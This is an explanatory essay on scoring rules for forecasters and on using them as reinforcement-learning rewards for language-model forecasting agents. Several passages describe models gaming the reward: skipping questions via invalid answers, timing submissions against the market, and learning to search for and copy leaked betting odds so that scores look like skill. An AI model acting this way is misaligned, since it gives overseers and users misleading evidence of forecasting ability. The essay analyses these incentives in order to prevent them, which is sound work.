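A forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can improve their average score without misreporting anything. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected score on it would be worse than 0.09. Any forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen their average, since even the better outcome gives a score above 0.3² = 0.09.

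Rewarding forecasters on their average score difference also gives them a reason to skip questions, even ones they know the answer to, as on the Peer Accuracy leaderboard. If the crowd forecasts 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, answering 0% gains only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that a good forecaster typically gains around 0.05, so answering would lower their average. The problem disappears if forecasters maximise the sum of their score differences instead. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest filling in the crowd's median for any question a forecaster skips, although this gives no credit for being the first to forecast.

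In training, the developer chooses the questions, but a model can effectively skip one by failing to produce a valid probability. If invalid answers earned zero under a market-relative reward, a model that usually does worse than the market, as all 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* did, would gain by not answering. *FutureWorld* prevents this by assigning −1 to invalid answers.

The opposite problem is rewarding people just for taking part. In 2021, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo criticised the points that Metaculus then used as its main score. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, they accepted that the score was proper but objected that on many questions a forecaster gained points even by being as wrong as possible. Someone who spent a second entering a random number on each of a thousand questions would get more points than someone who spent an hour researching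 one question. In a prediction market, the random guesser would lose money.

The complaint is compatible with the proof. A bonus for answering doesn't depend on which probability the forecaster reports, so it satisfies the independence condition, and honesty is still best for anyone who answers. But the bonus gives people a reason to answer when they know nothing.

Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, responded with *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a slightly positive average reward encourages them to do so. Being right still earned many more points than being wrong. He also argued that someone who wants to collect points without thinking does best by entering the existing average, which leaves the average unchanged.

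The last argument is only partly convincing. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who copy the average on many questions tend not to return to update their forecasts, so their old entries slow the crowd's response to news. One of the two, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that copying the median could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with the Baseline and Peer scores. According to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, Metaculus deliberately kept the reward for sharing many accurate predictions in the Baseline Accuracy ranking. Under the Peer score, a careless guess usually loses points.

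### Scores that run over time

Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the time before their first prediction, which encourages them to forecast early. Otherwise, they could wait until the answer was nearly obvious and be scored only on those last days.

Averaging the score over the whole time a question is open penalises forecasters who don't update. Suppose the crowd says 50% for the first 10 days of a 100-day question and 95% after that, and the event happens. Someone who forecast 60% on the first day and never returned has an average log difference of about −0.40, even though they beat the crowd when they forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to this in the old points system. Time-averaging is a fair way to reward a forecast that someone maintains, but a poor way to judge a single forecast.

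Averaging scores over the life of a question can also mean that an honest first forecast, left unchanged, doesn't get the best expected score. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening this year, is equally likely to happen at any time if it does, and resolves the question when it happens. If the score is zero for the time after an early resolution, the forecast counts for half the year on average if the event happens and for the whole year if it doesn't. The best single number to leave all year is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, because the honest probability falls as the months pass without the event. A developer who wants one forecast per question should therefore score it at one moment, against the reference at that same moment. Metaculus calls this a spot score, and by default takes it when the Community Prediction is revealed.

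For forecasters who do update, the zeros after an early resolution are essential. Sempere and Lawsen show what happens without them on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that averaged scores only over the time until resolution. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a year-long question and can't happen later. The first two weeks make up the whole average if it happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The forecast for those weeks therefore counts 26 times as much if the event happens, so by the rule for weights that depend on the outcome, the best report's odds are 26 times the odds the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74% for those two weeks.

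Subtracting the crowd's score wouldn't help, because the uneven weights would remain. Sempere and Lawsen's argument for ignoring the crowd's score assumes that the forecaster can't affect it, which is the independence condition. This assumption is a good approximation for a large crowd but a poor one for a question with five forecasters.

They also found a real question, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high in this way. They doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately, and one question isn't enough to show that the scoring was the cause. Good Judgment told them it had already raised the flaw during a forecasting programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, but other participants had voted not to correct it. The company also said that the platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring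 rule.

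## What subtracting a reference does to the training signal

Subtracting the crowd's score from a proper reward leaves the best report unchanged. It could still speed up or slow down training, because a language model improves through thousands of small updates. In the setup that most developers of forecasting models use, the crowd's score cancels out of every update, so subtracting it doesn't affect how quickly the model learns.

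### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses the policy gradient. The "policy" is the set of probabilities with which the model produces each possible answer. Write π(a) for the probability that it produces rollout a, and R for the reward that a earns. After sampling a, the algorithm changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − B) × ∇ log π(a).

Here ∇ log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes rollout a more likely, and B is a baseline in the reinforcement learning sense, an amount the trainer subtracts from the reward. Training makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above B and less likely if it is below.

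The choice of B doesn't affect the average update, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to one. Making one rollout more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel when weighted by how often the model samples each rollout:

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose a model forecasts 80% a quarter of the time and 60% otherwise, and a single parameter sets the split. The algorithm changes the parameter by 0.75 times the reward when the model samples 80%, and by −0.25 times the reward when it samples 60%. If a developer added 10 to every reward, the extra changes would be +7.5 a quarter of the time and −2.5 otherwise, which average zero. But each update would be mostly noise, so the model would need far more samples to learn the same thing.

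The proof requires B to be the same whichever rollout the model samples. B can depend on the question, the crowd's forecast and even the outcome. The same independence condition keeps a score difference proper, except that a rollout includes everything the model does before it reports a number. If an agent chooses when to submit its forecast, and B is the market's score at that moment, B depends on the rollout. The agent can then earn reward by answering when the market price is unusually inaccurate.

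### The model's rollouts as its peers

Most recent forecasting models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples K rollouts on the same question and uses their average reward as B. This average includes the rollout's own reward, so it isn't quite independent of the rollout. The centred reward equals (K − 1)/K times the gap between the rollout's score and the average of the other K − 1 scores, by the same algebra as for a Peer score that includes the forecaster's own score. With eight rollouts, the factor is 7/8. The gap is itself a Peer score in which the model's other rollouts replace the other forecasters.

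Ye and colleagues prove that group centring multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts in the group, which doesn't change its direction. Once the outcome is fixed, the other rollouts' rewards are independent of the rollout being scored, so subtracting them has no effect on average. The update shrinks only because the group average includes 1/K of the rollout's own reward. A trainer can compensate by taking slightly larger steps.

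Scoring a model's rollouts against each other has limits because they come from the same model. If all eight forecast 30% and the event happens, each gets a Peer score of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the developer instead subtracts the score of a crowd that forecast 90%, each rollout gets −0.48 under the Brier difference. That equals the group average, so the update is still zero.

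### Why the crowd's score cancels

All rollouts on a question share the same outcome and the same reference forecast, so the reference's score on that question is a single number, C. If Sᵢ is the raw score of rollout i, subtracting C from every rollout and then centring gives

(Sᵢ − C) − average of (Sⱼ − C) = Sᵢ − average of Sⱼ.

C disappears from each individual update, not just on average. A developer who rewards the difference from the market would therefore train the same model as one who used the raw score and the same random samples. Information-α, the Relative score and a Peer score against human forecasters all reduce to the log score in this way. The Baseline score does too, apart from a constant factor that acts like a change in step size.

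Dividing by the crowd's error affects the training signal differently from subtracting a reference. Suppose the crowd forecasts 80% and three rollouts report 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows the centred rewards first if the event happens, then if it doesn't.

| Rollout | Brier reward | Brier difference from the crowd | One minus the ratio to the crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.13 / +0.27 | −0.13 / +0.27 | −3.33 / +0.42 |
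| 70% | +0.03 / +0.03 | +0.03 / +0.03 | +0.67 / +0.04 |
| 90% | +0.11 / −0.29 | +0.11 / −0.29 | +2.67 / −0.46 |

If such events happen 70% of the time, the 70% rollout does best under the first two rewards, averaging +0.03 while the other two rollouts average −0.01. Under the ratio, the 90% rollout does best, averaging +1.73 compared with +0.48 for the honest 70% rollout. Centring doesn't remove this distortion, so the odds formula for the per-question skill score still applies.

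The skill score can be made proper by dividing the Brier difference by b(1 − b). The crowd's score then cancels, but the divisor remains as a weight on the question, so the developer could get the same updates by weighting the raw Brier reward. The reference doesn't cancel in Winkler's score, because rollouts on different sides of it have different divisors, but the score still rewards honesty.

The original version of GRPO also divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation. Subtracting C doesn't change the standard deviation either, but Ye and colleagues show that dividing by it can change which probability training favours.

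The cancellation holds only if the trainer subtracts C from every rollout, including those that fail to give an answer. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to research and forecast Polymarket questions. A submitted forecast earned 1 − (p − y)², and failing to submit one earned 0.55. An honest forecast earns at least 0.75 on average, so the model did better by answering, and its submission rate rose from 79% to nearly 100%. If the developers had subtracted the market's score from submitted forecasts only, a correct forecast ten points from the market price would have averaged 0.01, and the model would have done better by never answering and earning 0.55.

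For the market's score to cancel, the rollouts must also share a forecast date, because that score changes as the price moves. Ye and colleagues group forecasts by question and date, so the market's score would cancel in their groups, but it wouldn't in a group that mixed early and late forecasts.

### Where subtraction does matter

When training doesn't use per-question groups, subtracting the crowd's score can remove most of the luck from the reward without changing the average update. Suppose a model samples one rollout per question and reports 80% on events that happen 80% of the time. Its Brier loss is 0.04 or 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the crowd forecasts 75%, the crowd's loss minus the model's is +0.0225 or −0.0775, and the standard deviation falls to 0.04.

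In general, the standard deviation of the Brier difference is

2 × |p − b| × √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the true probability. The formula also covers the raw Brier score, with b = 50%, because a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Subtracting the crowd's score therefore reduces the noise in the reward only if the crowd's forecast is closer to the model's report than 50% is. If the model reports 55% and the crowd 75%, subtraction makes the standard deviation four times as large.

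Group centring reduces noise in the same way. The formula above also gives the standard deviation of a rollout's centred reward, with the group's average forecast as b. If the rollouts average 75%, the 80% rollout has the same noise of 0.04 without any crowd data. The crowd forecast would be most useful to a developer who can afford only one rollout per question, as might happen with agents that do long research. In Afifi and colleagues' environment, each rollout involves about 36,000 input tokens (words or parts of words).

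Another alternative to a group is a learned baseline, a prediction of the reward that the trainer subtracts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used one in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, with a method called ReMax and the negative Brier score as the reward. They used the market price only to evaluate the model. A learned baseline can capture how difficult a question is but not how it will turn out, so subtracting the market's score as well could have removed some of the remaining luck. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, combining seven forecasts from the ReMax model gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.192 for a model trained with group centring and 0.151 for the market.

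Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, trained small neural networks to decide each day whether to own Bitcoin or Tesla shares, bet against them or stay out. Their "alpha reward" subtracts the asset's log return from the portfolio's, so an agent that simply holds the asset gets a reward of zero. They argue correctly that this reward has the same optimal policies as the raw return as long as the agent's trades don't move the price, which is the independence condition again.

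They also claim that the subtraction reduces noise. This is true for an agent that holds the asset, whose reward has no variance after the subtraction. But an agent that stays out of the market has a raw return of zero, and subtracting the market's return makes its reward as volatile as Bitcoin. For an agent that bets against the asset, subtraction roughly doubles the volatility. As with the Brier score, subtracting the benchmark reduces noise only when the agent's behaviour is already close to it.

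In the test period, the best of the four algorithms gained 55% on Tesla, compared with 16% for holding the shares, and 1.6% on Bitcoin, which fell 34%. All four trained on the alpha reward, so these results don't show whether subtracting the reference helped.

Relative scores also make training progress easier to track. Afifi and colleagues' run used 64 new questions in each of its 33 steps. If every question were like the 80% example, the average raw reward in a batch would have a standard error of 0.24/√64 = 0.03. Sampling eight rollouts per question barely helps, because all eight share the same outcome. The 0.021 improvement in Brier score that Turtel and colleagues got from training GPT-OSS-120B would be hard to see on a curve of these averages. Subtracting the crowd's score would cut the standard error to 0.005. Testing each version of the model on the same fixed questions also removes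 most of this noise.

A reference also makes the final results easier to interpret. Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model, with a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions, beat every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than both, and the market price scored 0.189. The developers made the test difficult by keeping only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, and the models couldn't see the price. Still, comparing the models with each other reveals little about whether any of them could forecast these questions.

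### How weak the signal for leaving the crowd is

Suppose the crowd forecasts b, the true probability is q = b + d, and the model reports q. By the earlier formulas, the model's expected Brier gain over copying the crowd is d², with a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)), which is about d when q is near 50%. For a 5-point edge (d = 0.05), the average gain is 0.0025 per question and the standard deviation is about 0.05, twenty times as large.

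Averaging over N independent questions divides the noise by √N, so the gain reaches two standard errors when

N = 16q(1 − q) / d².

The table shows the number of resolved questions this takes.

| Edge over the crowd | True probability near 50% | Near 80% | Near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10,000 | 6,400 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 1,024 | 304 |
| 10 points | 400 | 256 | 76 |
| 20 points | 100 | 64 | 19 |

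Two standard errors is a lenient test, because a model whose true edge is exactly that large would pass only about half the time. *Foresight Arena* requires an 80% chance of detecting the edge, and estimates that detecting an average Brier gain of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved predictions. A gain of 0.02 corresponds to an edge of about 14 points on every question. In that analysis, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about four times as many predictions. That holds if the model still disagrees with the market by as much as before but is right less often. If its disagreements shrink along with the gain, the noise shrinks too, and twice as many predictions are enough.

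Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't strengthen this signal. If one rollout copies the crowd and another reports the honest forecast, their raw Brier rewards already differ by d² on average, with the same noise of 2d√(q(1 − q)).

Learning which way to move from the crowd's forecast takes fewer questions than learning that the full move is worthwhile. A rollout that moves a small step ε in the right direction gains 2dε − ε² on average, with noise 2ε√(q(1 − q)). For very small steps near 50%, the ratio of gain to noise is close to 2d, twice the ratio for the full move. With a 5-point edge, about 400 questions are therefore enough to show the direction, compared with 1,600 for the full move.

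A model usually sees each question only once, so it can learn where the crowd is wrong only if those questions have something in common. Suppose market prices on court cases were always 5 points too high, and a tenth of Afifi and colleagues' 2,113 training questions were about court cases. Those roughly 211 questions would be enough to detect an error of about 14 points for probabilities near 50%, but not one of 5 points. A 30-point error by the model would show up after about 45 questions. Training on outcomes should therefore correct a model's large errors long before it teaches the model where the crowd is slightly wrong.

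### What developers train on

No published forecasting system appears to use a crowd-relative proper score as its training reward. Developers generally train on the raw score and save relative scores for evaluation. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Scott Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic describe training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes/no questions. They used the Brier score as the reward and centred it within groups of eight rollouts. Training on the log score was less stable, possibly because a single bad forecast can produce a much larger penalty.

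Different probabilities almost always get different Brier rewards, so ties are rare and small groups of rollouts are enough. A reward of one point for beating the crowd would lose this advantage. If all eight rollouts in a group were on the same side of the crowd's forecast, they would all get the same reward and the update would be zero.

Jeen and colleagues tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament, where training raised its Baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved Yes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3. Someone who knew only roughly how often such events happen could therefore have earned more than half of the untrained model's score. Training increased the model's lead over this constant forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5.

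A version without Mantic's research or forecasting tools gained only 3 points from training and never reached the score that the full version had before training. Afifi and colleagues attribute the difference to the research. But that version also lacked the tools that let the model build a forecast from several scenarios, so the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the research.

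Chai and colleagues avoid outcome noise in the reinforcement learning stage by using a judge model for the reward. They used only 680 questions in that stage. If they had rewarded outcomes instead, that would have been enough to detect an edge over the crowd of about 8 points near 50%, but not a much smaller one. The drawback of using a judge model is that the forecasting model learns to score well by the judge's criteria, which may differ from what makes forecasts accurate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* uses the market price in the reward, but as the target for the forecast instead of a score to subtract.

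Training on a raw score can also improve a model's relative score. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on the negative Brier score, plus penalties for badly formatted answers, and used Information-α only for evaluation. Information-α improved from −0.726 to −0.399. Before training, the model typically gave the actual outcome about 52% less probability than the market did, and afterwards about 33% less.

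## When the model can see the crowd forecast

Subtracting the crowd's score from the reward usually makes no difference to what a model learns. Showing the model the crowd's forecast makes a large difference, because the honest answer that earns the most is then often close to that forecast. The argument has four steps:

1. A proper reward is highest, on average, when the model reports the best probability it can reach from everything it can see.
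2. If the model can see a good crowd forecast, that forecast is part of its evidence, and often the strongest part.
3. The model therefore earns the most by starting from the crowd forecast and moving away only as far as the rest of its evidence justifies.
4. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the best report, so the same holds under raw and relative rewards.

A model that does this isn't cheating, although a copied forecast tells a user who can see the original nothing new.

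The mathematics of proper scores determines which forecast a model should report to earn the highest expected score, but we need data to learn whether a particular crowd forecast is good evidence and whether a language model moves away from it by the right amount.

### What copying earns

Suppose a market prices half of its questions at 70% and the other half at 30%. The prices are calibrated, so events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time. Traders have missed one piece of evidence on each question, which is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by ten points. A question priced at 70% therefore has a true probability of either 80% or 60%.

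On those questions, copying the price gives an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Using the missed evidence as well gives 0.16 when the probability is 80% and 0.24 when it is 60%, which averages 0.20. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. The largest possible improvement on that is 0.05, and copying the price achieves 0.04, or four fifths of it, without any research. Questions priced at 30% give the same figures.

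Four forecasters use this information differently. A combiner uses both the price and the evidence. A copier repeats the price. A noisy copier randomly adds ten points to the price or subtracts ten from it, which makes its forecasts look independent. A researcher finds the evidence but can't see the price. Favourable evidence could mean a true probability of 80% or 40%, depending on the price, so the researcher's honest report is 60% after favourable evidence and 40% after unfavourable evidence.

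| Forecaster | Report when the price is 70% | Average Brier score | Gain over always saying 50% | Gain over the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combiner | 80% or 60%, following the evidence | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Copier | 70% | 0.21 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Noisy copier | 80% or 60%, at random | 0.22 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Researcher | 60% or 40%, following the evidence | 0.24 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

The last two columns differ by 0.04 in every row, so the gaps between forecasters are the same under both rewards. A market-relative reward gives the copier zero, but the researcher still scores 0.03 less than the copier.

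Both rewards also rank the researcher below a forecaster who adds random noise to the market price, even though the researcher is more useful to a user who can already see the price. If the price is 70% and the researcher reports 60%, a user who understands the set-up can infer that the evidence was favourable and raise the estimate to 80%. Doing this every time brings the user's score to 0.20. The noisy forecaster's report doesn't help the user.

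If the researcher model gains access to the price, it can improve by 0.03 by copying the price and by another 0.01 by learning to combine it with the evidence. It will probably learn to copy sooner, because every training question rewards trust in the price, while only questions about court cases can teach it to read evidence about court cases. Small edges also take many questions to show up in the rewards, about 1,600 for a 5-point edge by the earlier calculation. If the developer deducted more than 0.01 from the reward on each question where the model searched, a model that could see the price would do best by not searching.

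### When the crowd forecast is weaker evidence

If the model sees a price from ten days ago, the earlier example may apply, where the price is 70% but the news supports 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. Copying the price scores 0.21 in that example, and reading the news scores 0.17. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so copying captures half of the possible improvement.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, supplies a "freeze value" with each market question, which is the market price or the Metaculus Community Prediction from an earlier date (Kevin Murphy, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). On the benchmark's questions about share prices, the frozen figure is typically ten days older than the forecast. If the frozen market prices are equally old, a forecaster can beat them by reading ten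 days of news, without knowing anything that current traders don't.

The market may also be thin. When few people trade, a wrong price can last because correcting it earns too little to be worth anyone's time. If events priced at 70% in such a market happen only 60% of the time, copying the price scores 0.01 worse per question on average than reporting 60%. The model should still use the price, learning to report 60% when it sees 70% there, and should ignore it only if it carries no information. Afifi and colleagues kept only Polymarket questions with at least $5,000 in trading volume, a low threshold that still removes the thinnest markets.

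Traders may have already acted on the evidence a model finds, which strengthens the case for staying near the price. Suppose an article moved the market from 50% to 70%, and a model then reads the same article. If it treats the article as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 2.33 a second time and reports 84%. If 70% is the correct probability, its expected Brier score is about 0.231, compared with 0.21 for a model that read nothing and copied the price. A model can therefore forecast worse by doing more research if it can't tell which of its findings the price already reflects.

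Moving away from the market price is worthwhile when the model has evidence that traders lack. Afifi and colleagues argue that no research set-up reliably beats the market without non-public information. That may be too strong for thin or slow markets, where traders might not have read the public evidence carefully.

### What models do with a crowd forecast

In an early test, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model first gave its forecast as a range, and the researchers took the midpoint. They then told the model the human crowd's median, reminded it that single forecasters rarely beat crowds but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to revise its forecast as it saw fit.

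Both models improved after seeing the crowd's forecast. GPT-4's Brier score went from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The further a model's first forecast was from the crowd's, the more the model revised it, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. But a plain average of the first forecast and the crowd's median scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, significantly better than the models' own revisions. These comparisons don't include the crowd's median on its own, so they don't establish whether the models added any information to it.

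In 2026, Murphy tested a much stronger system, an agent that runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and takes up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web or use another tool, and it updates a probability and a list of the evidence for and against. He combined five independent attempts per question and compared versions of the agent on 200 market questions from ForecastBench. He scored them with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

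| What the forecast used | Brier Index | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without web search or price | 68.7 | 0.098 |
| Agent with web search | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| Price alone, with no model | 81.5 | 0.034 |
| Agent with web search and price | 84.2 | 0.025 |
| The same, plus pages from after the forecast date | 91.1 | 0.008 |

Only 25 of the 200 questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 12.5% to all of them would have scored 66.9. Without search, the agent scored barely higher. Search helped a great deal, but repeating the market price still scored higher than the agent's research. Adding the price to the research raised the score by 7.1 points. Then letting the agent read pages published after the forecast date, which amounts to looking up many of the answers, raised it by about as much again.

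The agent with both sources had an average Brier score about a quarter lower than the price alone, which is what a good combiner should achieve. But the evidence is weaker than that gap suggests. The April 2026 version of the paper reported that the agent, after a further calibration step, beat the price by a statistically significant 3.7 points. A later version reports a lead of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance on 200 questions. It also warns that the calibration results may be optimistic, because the calibration step learned partly from other forecasts on the same underlying questions.

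The agent may also have had a more recent price than the one it had to beat. One of its tools returns up to 60 days of price history for Polymarket and Manifold questions, ending at the forecast date. Murphy found little sign that this tool helped, and suggests that the language model may be unable to interpret the data.

He also checked four outside systems that had the frozen price, and none of them did significantly better than repeating it. Their results on market questions ranged from 0.6 points above the price to 4.9 below. GPT-5, which had the price but no search, finished 1.1 points below. Foresight-32B, a Lightning Rod Labs model trained with rewards from proper scoring rules, finished 0.2 points below on the 100 questions it answered. One would expect about that score from a well-trained model that leans on a visible price, or from a model whose research happened to add nothing,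 and the average score can't distinguish the two.

### What withholding the price costs

Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training because they wanted the model to learn to research. Each question in their environment had a forecast date 7 to 90 days before it resolved. The model had up to ten turns, in which it could make three web searches, read pages, and look up financial and economic data or old versions of Wikipedia articles. Without the price tools, it could earn reward only through its research and what it already knew.

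They also tested the same models on the same questions with and without the price. With the price, every model had a Brier score between 0.186 and 0.215, near the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat the crowd. Without it, Brier scores were 0.055 to 0.075 higher for the four leading commercial models and about 0.04 higher for the open Qwen model, both before and after training.

These losses in score are large. On the 265 test questions, the crowd scored only 0.061 better than always answering 50%, and a commercial model's score worsened by roughly that much when it couldn't see the price.

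They are also much larger than the trained model's lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 with the price hidden. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by ten points, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the gap. Giving both models the price would probably reverse their order. Subtracting the measured benefit of seeing the price from their scores leaves the trained model at about 0.21 and Opus between 0.18 and 0.20. Afifi and colleagues themselves warn that the choice of which agents see the price can reverse a comparison between them.

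Afifi and colleagues say training helped most clearly on the 104 questions where the price was between 30% and 70%. There the trained model scored 0.274, Opus 0.281 and the other three commercial models between 0.295 and 0.319. They argue that research and judgement matter most when the crowd is undecided. But always answering 50% would have beaten all of these models, and the crowd did better still, at 0.232. The same pattern would appear if training had mainly taught the model to be less confident, which helps most when the true probabilities are near 50%.

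Training also improved calibration when the price was visible. The average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened fell from 0.099 to 0.065. This improvement is hard to interpret because a model can become better calibrated by weighing its evidence more carefully or by staying closer to a calibrated price.

In one of the published transcripts, the trained model could have looked up the market price but never used the price tool. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a forecast date of 11 June. After a few searches the model's forecast was 8%. It rose to 75% when the model found an Al Jazeera article about nuclear negotiations, but the model then concluded that intermediaries were handling the talks and submitted 20%. The market was at 11% and the meeting didn't happen, so the model's Brier score was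 0.04. Copying the market price would have scored 0.012. Opus, working without the price, forecast 35% and scored 0.12.

A model that never sees prices in training gets no reward for learning how to use them, which could explain the transcript. But the untrained Qwen model benefited no more from seeing the price than the trained one did, so hiding prices during training may not be the cause.

A developer can also hide the price from the model and combine it with the model's forecast afterwards using a fixed rule, like the plain average that beat GPT-4's and Claude 2's own revisions. In the worked example, combining the researcher's report with the price recovers the full gain of 0.05. The developer has to set the rule using past questions, though, because the right weight for the model's forecast depends on how much information the model has that the market price doesn't reflect.

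### How odds leak in

A model without the price tool may still find market prices through web search. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites and their known mirrors, remove search results from after the forecast date, and have Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, check what remains. They chose Haiku after comparing five models on labelled examples, where it made no mistakes. These filters mainly stop the model from learning the outcome. A newspaper article from before the forecast date quoting a 30% chance on Polymarket could pass all of them, because it is on an ordinary site, has an acceptable date and doesn't reveal the outcome.

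Murphy's filter has the same gap. It is instructed to drop any result that describes events after the forecast date and keep those that cover only earlier ones. A second model then audited the results that the agent saw for a batch of 200 questions and flagged 21 of 1,375, or 1.5%. The flagged results came from 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web. But the audit looked for information from after the forecast date, so it would not flag an older article that quoted the odds.

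His comparison of runs with and without the price may also have had a leak. The agent kept its tools in the run without the supplied price, and if they included the price history, it could look up the price. Removing the tools improved its score on market questions from 77.1 to 79.1.

Training can make such leaks worse. In the worked example, a rollout that finds the price and copies it scores 0.21, while one that finds only the missed evidence scores 0.24. The update therefore makes the search that found the price more likely. Group centring doesn't cancel this, because only some of the rollouts found the price. Over thousands of questions, a model could learn to search for betting odds instead of evidence, and its falling Brier score would look like better forecasting.

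It isn't always clear what should count as a crowd forecast. The same election may trade on several markets, bookmakers publish odds on sport, and news reports quote them. About a third of Afifi and colleagues' training questions concern cryptocurrency or finance, where the model's own data tools return market prices. For a question about whether Bitcoin will be above some level next month, the current price and its recent volatility already imply a probability, and few people would consider it copying to use them.

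### Hiding the forecast from people

Metaculus has the same problem with its human users and their bots, so it hides the Community Prediction at the start of many questions. When Schoenegger and colleagues collected the models' forecasts for the first part of their study, human forecasters still couldn't see the crowd's forecast on 15 of the 31 questions.

Hiding the crowd forecast stops the copying bot described earlier only until the forecast appears. A spot score taken at the moment of the reveal is harder to exploit, because the bot has to commit to a number before it sees the crowd forecast. It can still look for a similar question on another market.

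Hiding the crowd forecast for a period also protects its accuracy. Suppose 100 people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 2 points. If half of them copy the average of the others instead of doing research, that standard deviation rises to 2.8 points, which adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. If only four people still do research, it rises to 10 points and adds about 0.01. A crowd can therefore include many copiers before its forecast gets much worse, but if most of the crowd were models that had learned to copy, the forecast would be of little use to them.

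Murphy did most of his early development on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI bots. These questions had no crowd forecast for the model to see, so he could measure the value of search and reasoning directly.

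## Using the crowd forecast as the training target

A developer who hides the crowd forecast from a model can still train on it, by treating it as the right answer. The reward is then closeness to the price, for example

reward = −(p − b)²,

and the outcome doesn't enter the formula. This is a different goal from beating the crowd. Suppose the price is 60%, the model reports 80% and the event happens. The Brier difference from the market is +0.12, but the closeness reward is −0.04. Copying the price earns zero under both, and under the closeness reward no forecast can earn more than that.

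One practical reason to train on market prices is that open questions already have them, so a developer doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve, and the model can't have memorised the outcomes. Prices also provide probabilities as training targets, rather than just 0 or 1.

### What the model learns to report

When the model can't see the price, the price could have several values given what the model has seen. Write b̄ for their average. The expected loss of a report p is

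(p − b̄)² + variance of the price,

which is lowest at p = b̄. The best report is therefore the average price given the model's evidence. The log version of the reward, b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p), has the same best report.

Suppose traders have read the same article as the model, plus some polls that the model hasn't seen. After such an article, the price is 80% half the time and 60% the other half, depending on the polls. The model does best by reporting 70%. If the prices are right, these events also happen 70% of the time, so training on outcomes would teach the model the same number.

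The price and the outcome both average 70%, but the price is less noisy. Its standard deviation is 10 points, compared with 46 for the outcome. The outcome's variance of 0.21 is the sum of the price's variance, 0.01, and 0.20 from the luck that remains once the price is known. Training on the price removes the 0.20, so estimating the 70% to a given precision takes 21 times as many outcomes as prices.

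The same effect occurs in knowledge distillation, where a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities instead of only the correct answers. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with observing that training on true probabilities has lower variance than training on sampled labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adds that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which isn't always the one that gets the most answers right.

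In reinforcement learning, the lower noise shows up in the comparison between rollouts. For two rollouts that report p₁ and p₂, with t as the target, the first one's reward minus the second's is

p₂² − p₁² + 2t(p₁ − p₂).

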